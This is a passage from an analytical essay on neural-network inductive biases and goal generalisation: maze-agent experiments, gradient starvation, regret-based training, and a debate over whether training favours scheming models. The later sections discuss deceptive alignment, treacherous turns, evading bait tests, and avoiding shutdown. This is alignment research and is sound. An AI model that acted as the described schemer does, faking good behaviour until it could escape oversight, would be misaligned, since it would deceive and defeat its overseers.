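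Early values could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage had mainly strengthened the first agent's existing preference for red, so reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

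### Predicting preferences from the training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million weights, with a model with ten adjustable numbers, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The model first describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The agent's value for the object is

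$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers that change in training. $S$ is the saliency matrix, which stays fixed and determines how quickly each feature gains value. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the model gives the probability that the agent reaches $a$ first as

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, so reaching an object with a value of 0 is as likely as reaching neither.

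The next step is to simulate training. The simulation changes $w$ in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. It also includes a bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, because real agents do not always succeed. If the maze contains only the goal, the gradient works out as

$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\; S^{T}\phi, \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

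Everything in front of $S^T\phi$ is a single number, so $w$ moves along a straight line. It stops when $v = 1/\tau$, which gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi.$$

The settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the formula moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. A second training stage then moves $w$ from there to the nearest point on the second goal's surface. Multi-stage training is thus a series of projections, each of which changes $w$ only as much as the new goal requires.

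A small example shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose that $S$ has the entries 2 for red, 2 for diamond and 3 for cross on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, that $w$ starts at zero, and that $\tau = 1$, so that training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. The two features of the goal share any increase in proportion to the squares of their entries, just as the influence of an input grew with the square of its scale in the two-bit version of CoinRun. A red cross therefore splits an increase 4 to 9 in favour of the cross, and a red diamond splits it evenly. The final values are:

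| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the agent gives red a value of 0.5 when it first sees a red cross. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, so the cross gains half as much value as it would have in a new agent. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This agent ends up preferring diamonds to crosses, although it trained on crosses last. The agent in the third row has the opposite preference. If the two goals share no feature, training on one doesn't change the values learned from the other, so order makes no difference.

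The full matrix also has off-diagonal entries, which let training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted model, for example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings. Brown and Young point out that the method resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. That model explains why an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light.

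Finally, an outer loop fits $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ by adjusting them until the simulated preferences match the observed ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these 57 numbers, so the model's predictions differ between agents only because of their training history. The fitted feature strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Shape therefore only tends to beat colour, since red and blue are both stronger than the diamond.

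### How much of the history matters

Brown and Young scored each model by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower scores are better. Random guessing scored 0.368. The best possible score for a model that adds up values across features was 0.125, which required separate numbers for each agent, 2,980 in all. Latent policy gradients scored 0.151, 89% of the way from random guessing to that limit. The score was almost the same for training histories left out of the fitting.

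In a harder test, the model was fitted only to agents with one training stage and then used to predict the preferences of agents with two. It scored 0.185, against 0.378 for random guessing (lower is better). The rules for one stage therefore largely apply to a second, at least in these mazes.

A rival model that used only the most recent training stage covered just 67% of the distance between guessing and the limit, so earlier goals clearly matter. A second rival, which treated the two stages as simultaneous, covered 88%, almost as much as the full model. It did somewhat worse in the harder test, with a score of 0.202. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture it fully.

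This weakens the case for path dependence somewhat, because a learner that settled on the simplest goal compatible with all the data from both stages would also be unaffected by their order. The result does count against a simplicity view that considers only the final task, since agents with the same final training goal had predictably different preferences. But a simplicity view that also counts the earlier stage as training data is compatible with most of the findings.

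The experiments have other limits. Each training history had only one random seed, and the colour-versus-shape study showed that the seed alone can change a preference. Brown and Young reply that the many similar histories partly substitute for repeated seeds, which is reasonable for averages but less so for the individual agents described above. All the agents used the same small convolutional network (a standard design for images) and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and none was trained in more than two stages. The saliency matrix also comes from the behaviour of trained agents, so, as with the compression theory's description lengths, a researcher must first train many networks of the same kind to learn what is salient to them.

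Elsewhere the evidence on path dependence is mixed. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2022) describes two extremes. With high path dependence, training runs that fit the data equally well can generalise very differently, depending on the route each one took. As evidence, the post cites copies of the language model BERT that were trained further on identical data and then generalised in completely different ways. With low path dependence, similar runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. Here the post cites work by Mingard and colleagues in which gradient descent found particular functions about as often as randomly drawn weights would. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both extremes possible, along with anything in between.

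### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Agents seemed to choose by colour in one set of mazes and mostly by shape in the other. The colour grids explain part of this disagreement. An agent that relies on the red grid barely detects a green line, so its choice of the yellow gem is weak evidence of how much it values shape. Agents that can see both objects are more informative. With a green line, these would be the agents that rely on the green grid, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think those agents chose the line. The test with the white gem and the yellow line suggests the same thing. Both objects are visible in the red and green grids, and only one capable agent in 512 strongly preferred the object with the right colour and the wrong shape.

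The studies also used different networks, image sizes and shapes. Nobody has trained one kind of network in both sets of mazes, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

evhub's post uses colour and shape to illustrate inductive bias in general. Suppose a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and then sees the same shapes with their colours swapped. According to the post, networks always go by colour, because colour is easier for gradient descent to use. Brown and Young's agents are a counterexample to "always", although they were choosing goals and not labels.

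In a comment on the post, TurnTrout argued that such results have more to do with the data than with inductive bias. The comment concerns image classifiers, which often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training commonly uses random crops of each photograph. If the crops are small, the members of a class share a texture but no consistent shape, so the network has to use texture. TurnTrout added that networks reliably learn shapes when the crops keep more of the image. A vision system modelled on that of primates also relied on texture, he noted, which suggests that the cause is not unique to artificial networks. evhub replied that it makes little sense to ask whether data or inductive bias matters more, because fixing only one leaves the result almost completely undetermined. evhub also had not claimed that the biases were unique to artificial networks.

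The reply is right in principle, but TurnTrout's point matters in practice. If changing how a program crops photographs can reverse which feature the network prefers, the preference is not a fixed property of the architecture. The black walls and the encoding of yellow had similar effects in the mazes. A claim about salience therefore has to specify the network, the form of its inputs and its training data.

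### How one feature starves another

The blocking in Brown and Young's agents has a counterpart in image classifiers, called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

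The cause lies in cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers. With two classes, let $m$ be the network's score in favour of the correct label. The error on that example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, $m$ is about 0 and the pull is 0.5. If the network then learns one feature well enough to bring $m$ to 5, the pull falls to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. A second feature in the same example could predict the label just as well, but the example now provides hardly any gradient for learning it.

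Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by the end result. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger leaves the network less responsive to $j$. They prove that for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof uses the constant-kernel approximation for very wide networks. With squared error, the error patterns in such a network shrink independently of one another, but cross-entropy makes them interact.

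Their simplest experiment used points in a plane, with two classes that curved around each other. The network at first used both horizontal and vertical position to separate the classes. Shifting the points slightly let a straight line separate them, though only by a narrow margin. The network trained on the shifted points relied on horizontal position alone and drew its boundary very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the architecture and applying several standard remedies made no difference.

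The remedy they propose, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps the network from becoming so confident that the examples have little further effect on its training. They tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as low or high. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%.

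The improved network still used colour. On images with colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, about what relying entirely on colour would give. But the improved network had also learned the digits and was less confident in its predictions from colour, so the digits usually determined its answer. However, the experimenters tuned every method's settings on the test environment, which a developer cannot do without knowing in advance which feature will mislead the network.

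Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment closer to the problem of goals, in which a network is trained on a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either gives perfect results on the book. Once it follows the arrows, training gives no further pressure to learn chess, even though the book contains everything needed to do so. They see the problem as the network's failure to learn chess as well, rather than its learning the arrows. The same may apply to a CoinRun agent. If it already gets nearly every coin by running right, learning to recognise the coin can add very little to its reward.

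A network that has learned to use both chess and arrows must still pick a move when an arrow points to a bad one. If training never includes such a position, the move it picks again depends on the relative salience of the two features.

### Giving rare situations more weight

Another approach is to find the situations where the proxy goal fails and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in their mouse mazes. In one environment, the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner. Ordinary training taught the agent to go to the corner unless about 10% of the levels distinguished that proxy from the intended goal. In the environment where about 1% had been enough, the cheese nearly always lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish.

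The corner may have been harder to dislodge as a proxy because a fixed place is easier to learn than an object that moves, whereas a dish and a piece of cheese should be about equally easy to learn. This explanation fits the simplicity view as well as the salience view, and the experiments do not test it.

An agent that fails only in rare levels loses little average reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising average reward. Worst-case regret is the largest shortfall from the best possible reward in any level. If an agent that pursues the proxy loses half the possible reward in one level out of a thousand, its average regret is 0.0005, but its worst-case regret is 0.5.

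Minimizing worst-case regret provably rules out the failure if training comes close enough to the optimum. The agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect agent would have zero regret in every level, which makes zero the lowest possible worst-case regret. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, so its average regret after deployment is also at most $\varepsilon$, however common the distinguishing levels become. The guarantee covers only levels that were available during training.

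In practice, a second program acts as an adversary. It stores levels where the agent's regret appears high and trains the agent on them. A more advanced version also makes edited copies of those levels. Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible reward in a level. In some runs the program used the highest reward any version of the agent had achieved there, and in others it calculated the true maximum with an algorithm written for the task.

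The adversaries usually picked out the distinguishing levels. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels distinguished the goals, while ordinary training still failed at that share. The editing adversary with the true maximum worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

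The weak point is the estimate of regret. In the third environment, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. The rare distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent with the proxy goal wasted time on keys it could not use. Agents seldom scored well in those levels by luck, so the program underestimated the achievable score and calculated little regret. The editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

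If the original set contains no distinguishing levels, an adversary cannot succeed by only selecting levels or varying them slightly. In that case, it succeeded only when its edits could create distinguishing levels. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these levels. A developer who uses it does not need to know which proxy would be most salient to the network, but does need to generate situations in which that proxy fails and judge the agent's behaviour in them correctly.

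## Whether these biases favour deceptive goals

A schemer is an agent that performs well in training only to gain power later. Training it on situations where a proxy goal fails does not help, because if it recognises that it is in training, it behaves as its developers intend in every situation they construct. Almost any long-term goal would lead it to do this, so whether training produces a schemer or an agent that pursues the intended goal depends on inductive bias. Some people have argued from simplicity bias that training favours schemers, and others have argued from spectral bias that it does not.

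### The simplest goal for a schemer

Evan Hubinger gave the best-known argument from simplicity in a 2022 talk. He assumed that developers train a model in such varied situations that it has to understand exactly what they want, and asked what goal it would then have. The model could have the intended goal built in. It could have a pointer to that goal, such as "do what this person asks for", and work out the rest from its knowledge of the world. Or it could pursue some unrelated long-term goal and behave well so that training doesn't change that goal.

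Under low path dependence, where similar training runs all end at the same simple solution, Hubinger compares these models by their complexity, which he divides into three parts:

$$K(\text{model}) = K(\text{world knowledge}) + K(\text{planning}) + K(\text{goal}).$$

All the candidates need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in the last term, the number of bits needed to specify the goal. Suppose the intended goal takes 500 bits, an accurate pointer to it 100, and the simplest long-term goal 20. The deceptive model, which has the simplest long-term goal, then has the shortest description. If the developers want something more complicated, the first two numbers go up but the third stays at 20. The deceptive model doesn't have to store the intended goal as its own, because it can work out what the developers want each time it runs.

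This argument works only if the intended goal is complex. Hubinger guessed that models trained purely to predict text would not become deceptive, mainly because prediction is such a simple goal. He also offered the three-part division as a convenient picture, not a description of real networks. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a schemer's extra reasoning might need its own parameters, so the difference might not be limited to the goal. Program length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, but a constant of a few hundred bits could easily reverse the order of two goals that differ by 80 bits.

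Hubinger reached the same conclusion for high path dependence, where the route through training matters. Early in training, a model picks up proxy goals, such as going right in CoinRun. It also learns about the world and eventually about its own training. By then it has more information about what the developers want than its proxies reflect, and gradient descent can increase reward by connecting that information to its actions. One way is to replace the proxies with an accurate pointer to the developers' goals. This could take many corrections, because simple pointers tend to be slightly wrong. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a person. Another way is to extend a proxy from "coins in this episode" to "coins at any time". Hubinger thinks this is a small change, after which the model's existing planning ability leads it to behave well in order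 to get coins later. Reward then no longer depends on what the proxy is, so training stops correcting it.

The last step has some support from Brown and Young's agents, which often kept early values that later training did nothing to lower. The earlier steps are much more speculative. They require a model that already plans well and understands its own training while its goals are still crude, and nobody has measured whether extending a goal's time horizon takes only a small change to a network's weights.

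### What the extra reasoning costs

A preference for fast computation, by contrast, works against deceptive goals. A deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, whereas a model with the intended goal can skip this step. Hubinger accepts this but doubts that developers can make much use of it, because he expects pressure to compute less to make models worse.

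His evidence is double descent, in which test error can rise as networks get larger, peak around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then fall again. In his example, which uses language models trained to translate, the smallest network that fits the data generalises worst. This evidence is indirect, because a small network has fewer parameters as well as less computation, and the graph does not separate their effects.

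Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of both effects. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters, a millionth of the model. A schemer with a trivially simple goal would save no more than that. It would probably save much less, because it has to understand honesty anyway to fake it. It would save only the extra parameters needed to use that concept as a goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

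To estimate how much extra computation scheming takes, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps per input and, if it schemes, needs at least ten of them to decide to behave well. That is 0.1% of its computation, whereas scheming saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. A schemer also has to check whether an apparent opportunity to seize power is real, which could be difficult if developers keep setting traps. It could store the decision to behave well, but it may have to repeat this check constantly.

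He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simple goal. But he calls the calculation hazy, and thinks both effects could be smaller than the effect of, say, stopping training a little earlier. He puts little weight on another argument against scheming, that an agent that values its task directly may do it better than one that does it for some distant reward. He takes most seriously a loose counting argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. Even this argument moves him only somewhat, and towards agnosticism rather than conviction.

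Carlsmith's percentages make sense if a simple goal helps by leaving parameters free for other uses. But simplicity may also matter because the starting weights favour simple functions, a possibility he mentions but leaves out of the estimate. If a function's probability halves with each extra bit of complexity, as in the calculation for Mingard and colleagues' small networks, then the simpler goal's advantage does not depend on the size of the network. A goal that is 50 bits simpler would be $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely. Any additional machinery for scheming would be penalised at the same rate, and could easily take more than 50 bits. The same saving can therefore be negligible or decisive, depending on how the bias works. Hubinger says it is unclear whether the deceptive model is ahead by something like 10 bits or 10,000.

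Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt the simplicity argument. If training always selected the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happened to be "maximise hydrogen", then a model trained to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and most stories about scheming involve a goal with some connection to training. One could reply that goals are simpler for a network if they concern things that mattered in training. But the intended goal and the reward mattered most, so by the same reasoning they would be simpler too.

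### Counting goals

Carlsmith sets out a stricter counting argument alongside the loose one. It starts from the claim that a model without deceptive motives needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. The conclusion is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem shows how counting goals can yield a proof, although it concerns avoiding shutdown, not deception. Suppose a training-compatible goal makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation. In training, the agent never saw the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from that situation, so swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the others produces another training-compatible goal.

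Suppose that shutting down is worth 5, and that the agent could instead stay in a state worth 0.3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth ten times as much as one step, or 3, so shutting down is better. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.3 and staying is worth 50, so staying is better. If there are 99 states like this, swapping rewards turns each goal that favours shutdown into 99 different goals that favour carrying on, and no two shutdown goals produce the same one. At least 99% of the goals related by such swaps therefore lead the agent to carry on.

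This share is a probability only because Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random. If instead each extra bit halved a goal's probability, and the goal favouring shutdown were ten bits simpler than each of its 99 partners, it would be about a thousand times as likely as any one of them. The agent would then shut down with a probability of 91%. If the partners were simpler, the probability of carrying on would rise above 99%. The theorem also assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that it cares a good deal about the future, and that no reward is negative. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, co-wrote the more general theorem on which this one relies, and later gave that work as an example of an irrelevant counting argument.

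Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the strict argument by giving a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network that generalises beyond its training data must compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise. By this reasoning, training should always produce networks that fail on new data, but in practice networks usually generalise.

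Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get every training problem right. Fewer than one in $10^{180{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, but the network still generalised.

Neural networks can overfit badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing poorly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to the ones it found. The training process must therefore strongly favour some solutions over others.

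Belrose and Pope trace the failure of both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Bertrand's paradox, for example, asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's ends are random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a random radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disk. One cannot choose between these answers without knowing how the chord is drawn. Belrose and Pope think the same problem arises when counting goals. They also doubt that networks have goals apart from their behaviour, and if networks don't, there is nothing definite to count. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously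 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parallel refutes any argument that treats all functions or goals that fit the training data as equally likely, including a literal reading of the uniform draw in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. It is much weaker evidence that networks learn the intended goal, because the new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems. An agent can generalise very well to new problems of the same kind while pursuing a proxy. For example, Koch and colleagues' CoinRun agents handled unfamiliar levels skilfully but ran past the coin they were meant to collect.

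Belrose and Pope make a similar reply to the simplicity argument. They argue that a network that overfits could output a constant for every new input, which is simpler than generalising, yet training does not favour such networks. The parallel is less convincing here, because the network would still have to recognise the training inputs and memorise their answers. Its whole description could therefore be much longer than that of a rule that generalises.

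### Counting programs instead

In the discussion beneath the essay, Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs that compute each function, including programs with parts that do nothing. Suppose that programs are 100 bits long and have to fit some points on a straight line. Stating the rule for the line takes 20 bits and the other 80 can be anything, so $2^{80}$ programs compute the line. Memorising the points takes 60 bits, which leaves 40 to determine the outputs elsewhere, so $2^{40}$ programs memorise the points, and they compute up to $2^{40}$ different functions. The line is thus about a trillion times as likely as all the memorising functions together, and counting programs correctly predicts that the learner will generalise.

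The argument for scheming still holds after this correction, but it becomes the simplicity argument again. Steven Byrnes, another participant, pointed out that counting programs and comparing their description lengths are equivalent. If a program has a blank space for its goal, and "helpfulness" takes 30 bits to write, then a helpful program needs exactly those bits in the blank, while a scheming program works with any of the $2^{30}$ possible fillings. Either method therefore gives the schemer a 30-bit advantage. If scheming needed 40 bits of additional machinery, the helpful program would have the advantage. Byrnes replies that the question is about powerful AI, which will be able to plan and deceive whatever its goal is.

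Belrose replied that counting programs in this way is not indifference, since it gives short programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from indifference about single bits. If each bit on an endless tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular program of $L$ bits appears at the start with probability $2^{-L}$. Belrose knew the derivation but denied that deep learning approximates such a prior in any meaningful sense. Belrose thought that if the prior does favour schemers, that is a reason not to use it as a model of machine learning, and that research on spectral bias is a better foundation because it is rigorous and concerns actual networks.

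Hubinger conceded part of this. He was happy to count settings of a network's weights instead, but said that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively. He had used the formalism to expose a mistake in the essay, not to prove that deception is likely. Turner was not satisfied, because Hubinger had said in the talk that there was essentially only one model with the intended goal built in. This makes no sense as a count of weight settings, because many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. Hubinger replied that the talk was informal. Turner thought that the formal notation gave the worry about deception undue credibility.

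The experiments on small networks suggest an answer between these positions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random weights strongly favour functions with short descriptions, so Belrose's denial is too strong for these networks. But program length is an imperfect measure of what they favour, as parity shows, and the preferred complexity depends on the activation function. Nobody has measured how likely random weights are to produce anything as abstract as an honest or a deceptive goal.

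Hubinger would rather rely on experiments, and cited *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which he and colleagues trained hidden bad behaviour into language models and then tried to remove it with safety training. Deceptive reasoning disappeared from the small models but not from the larger ones, and he said this disproved the idea that training naturally removes it. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, so the result is weak evidence about deception that a network develops by itself as a means to some other goal. Hubinger accepted that "disprove" was perhaps too strong but still considered the result the strongest evidence available.

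Neither side has shifted much since. In comments written after GPT-5 appeared in 2025, one reader grudgingly rated the essay +9 for the parallel with overfitting, but argued that the CoinRun experiments are evidence against the claim that training cannot produce the intended goal. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the levels was enough to produce it, even though astronomically many strange rules would also fit those levels. Another participant replied that under any reasonable prior, the unintended ways of generalising still far outweigh the intended one.

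Byrnes replied that CoinRun was the wrong test because its agents cannot scheme. Moving the coins rules out most of their unintended goals, but would rule out none of a schemer's. The reader lowered the rating to +1 in light of his comment. Byrnes also said that counting arguments provide negligible evidence without scheming, and he was unsure whether scheming is a good way to think about current language models. He accepted that speed counts against deception, but suspected that the effect was tiny.

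### A sudden turn as a high-frequency function

The argument from spectral bias seems to have first appeared in Belrose and Pope's essay, as one item in a short list. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. But a schemer has to behave well until subtle cues indicate that it could escape, and then behave completely differently (a "treacherous turn"). If this is a high-frequency behaviour, networks should tend not to learn it.

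A function of bits can illustrate this, although it is a toy model and not evidence about real systems. Let $b(x)$ be the intended response to a request $x$, with $+1$ for carrying it out and $-1$ for refusing. Add a flag $t$, which is $+1$ whenever the model has no chance to seize power and $-1$ when it does. In training, $t = 1$ always. A model that reverses its behaviour as soon as it gets the chance computes

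$$f(x,t) = t\,b(x).$$

This function fits the training data as well as $b(x)$ does, but each of its products contains one more bit. The minimum-degree rule therefore selects $b(x)$, which ignores the flag. In the random features model with 100 bits, the leak is about 1%. When the flag changes, the output is therefore still 98% of $b(x)$, and the response to each request stays the same.

Subtler cues strengthen the argument. Suppose the model turns only if three cues all equal $-1$, and training includes every other combination. The function for this behaviour contains products with all three cues, so its degree is three higher than that of $b(x)$. The function that ignores the cues again has the lowest degree. This fits Carlsmith's point that it may be hard for a schemer to tell a real opportunity from a trap.

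However, the minimum-degree rule keeps whatever behaviour was common in training, whether or not that behaviour is safe in a new situation. Suppose the developers want the model to stop and ask for help when $t = -1$, but never include such a case in training. The rule drops this safeguard for the same reason that it drops the treacherous turn.

It is also unclear whether a real treacherous turn would be a high-frequency behaviour. A model that gains control of a company's computers may receive inputs very different from those in training, and even a function that changes gradually can change a lot between distant inputs. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the outputs of image classifiers change little within a class but sharply between classes. If a network distinguishes "under supervision" from "in control" as sharply as it distinguishes two kinds of object, spectral bias is little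 reason to expect the same behaviour in both.

AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases?* (2024) presents the argument as an example of the reasoning that would be possible if researchers knew the biases of AI models. A commenter on that page found it too vague, because nobody knows how to build high-level concepts such as deception out of low-frequency components and check whether the result is low-frequency. The commenter found claims that certain goals have a short description length about as hand-wavy. Both criticisms seem fair, because researchers can calculate degree and estimate description length for functions of a few bits, but not for a goal such as "seize power when it is safe".

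### An agent that plans needs no flag

The bit example assumes that the network learns a separate response to the flag. An agent that chooses actions by predicting their consequences would not need one. Suppose that, by the standard of such an agent's goal, seizing power is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and continuing to obey is worth 40. If $p$ is the agent's estimate of the chance of success, it obeys as long as

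$$100\,p < 40.$$

In training, $p$ is never above 0.01, so the agent always obeys. When $p$ later reaches 0.5, it stops obeying. The left side of the comparison changes smoothly with $p$, and nothing in the agent represents the end of training. Its goal and its way of choosing actions stay the same, and only its knowledge of the situation changes.

In chess, for example, moving one pawn by one square can change which move is best, so a good player's behaviour is a jagged function of the position. A table listing a response to every position would be enormous, but the rule "choose the move most likely to win" is short if the player can already look ahead. Networks have learned to play chess very well, so spectral bias does not prevent them from learning behaviour this jagged when training rewards it.

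Defenders of the high-frequency argument can reply that training never rewarded the treacherous turn, and that "always obey" fits the data with a much smoother function. This is a good reply if the network learns separate responses to different situations. It is weaker if the network has to plan to do well at its other tasks, because then it already has the planning machinery that produces the turn. An agent that plans for the intended goal uses the same machinery, and its behaviour may change just as sharply between similar inputs. If the bias acts on this machinery rather than on the final behaviour, it favours neither agent, and the outcome depends on which goal the network can represent more easily and on what it learned first.

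Belrose and Pope argue that modern deep networks are ensembles of shallower ones, in which the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve would be hard to implement. This limit applies to what a network can do in a single pass from input to output. It matters much less for language models that write out their reasoning before they act, because they can make many passes and feed the result of each into the next.

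Developers could also make the flag vary in training by giving a model fake opportunities to seize power. In the bit example, a model that turned whenever $t = -1$ would then receive corrections, so training would favour $b(x)$ even without the bias. Hubinger expects such baits to expose some early deceptive models. But he thinks retraining a model that takes the bait would probably make it more careful about when to act rather than less deceptive, because making it more cautious is a smaller change than replacing its goal. For the agent in the planning example, that could mean assigning a lower $p$ to anything that might be a trap. It would then obey whenever it suspected a test, while keeping the same goal.

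## Whether a simple function means a simple goal

A planning agent can have a goal that is simple to describe and still behave in a complicated way. This matters because researchers have measured the biases on functions from inputs to outputs, while the predictions are about goals.

A goal can be simple even when the function needed to pursue it is not, as the game of Nim shows. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone wins. "Take the last stone" is a very short goal. To pursue it perfectly, a player writes the size of each pile in binary and tries to leave an even number of ones in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones, and taking two stones from the pile of 3 makes it even. This rule is built from parities, a kind of function on which networks generalise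 poorly. "Take as many stones as possible each turn" is about as short a goal, but a player can pursue it just by taking the largest pile.

Suppose a network learns to play Nim only from positions with a single pile. Taking the whole pile is then the best move whether the goal is to take the last stone or to take the most stones. With piles of 1 and 3, the two goals call for different moves. A player who wants the last stone takes two from the larger pile, while a player who wants the most stones takes all three and leaves the last stone to the opponent. A bias towards smooth functions favours the second goal, but a bias towards goals with short descriptions hardly distinguishes the two.

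In chess, too, the reward function is simpler than the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy, especially in tasks that need planning.

A simple function, such as a reflex, may not correspond to a simple goal. "Keep the wall on your left" is a very simple rule for a maze agent, but it leads to the exit in some mazes and makes the agent circle the same block forever in others. No short description of an outcome fits both results, unless the goal is just to keep the wall on the left.

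Which kind of simplicity matters probably depends on what the network can already do. A network that looks ahead may need only a small change to switch from one Nim goal to the other, while one that doesn't would have to learn the parities or the lookahead from scratch. An experimenter could test this by training two groups of networks on single-pile positions, after first teaching one group to search ahead in other games. If only that group then played for the last stone, this would indicate that the length of the goal matters once a network can plan.

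### The language of description

Which goal is simpler also depends on the language used to describe them. Suppose language A has a built-in command for moving right, and language B has a built-in coin detector. In A, "go right" might take 5 bits and "get the coin" 60, so "go right" is the simpler goal. In B, "go right" might take 30 bits and "get the coin" only 5, so the ranking is reversed.

The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits such disagreements. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

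$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

The constant $c$ is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it does not depend on $x$. For a file of a billion bits, a constant of a thousand bits hardly matters. But when comparing two goals, a change of language is certain to preserve their order only if their lengths differ by more than $2c$. In the coin example $c$ is at least 55, so a gap of 55 bits is too small to guarantee the order. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

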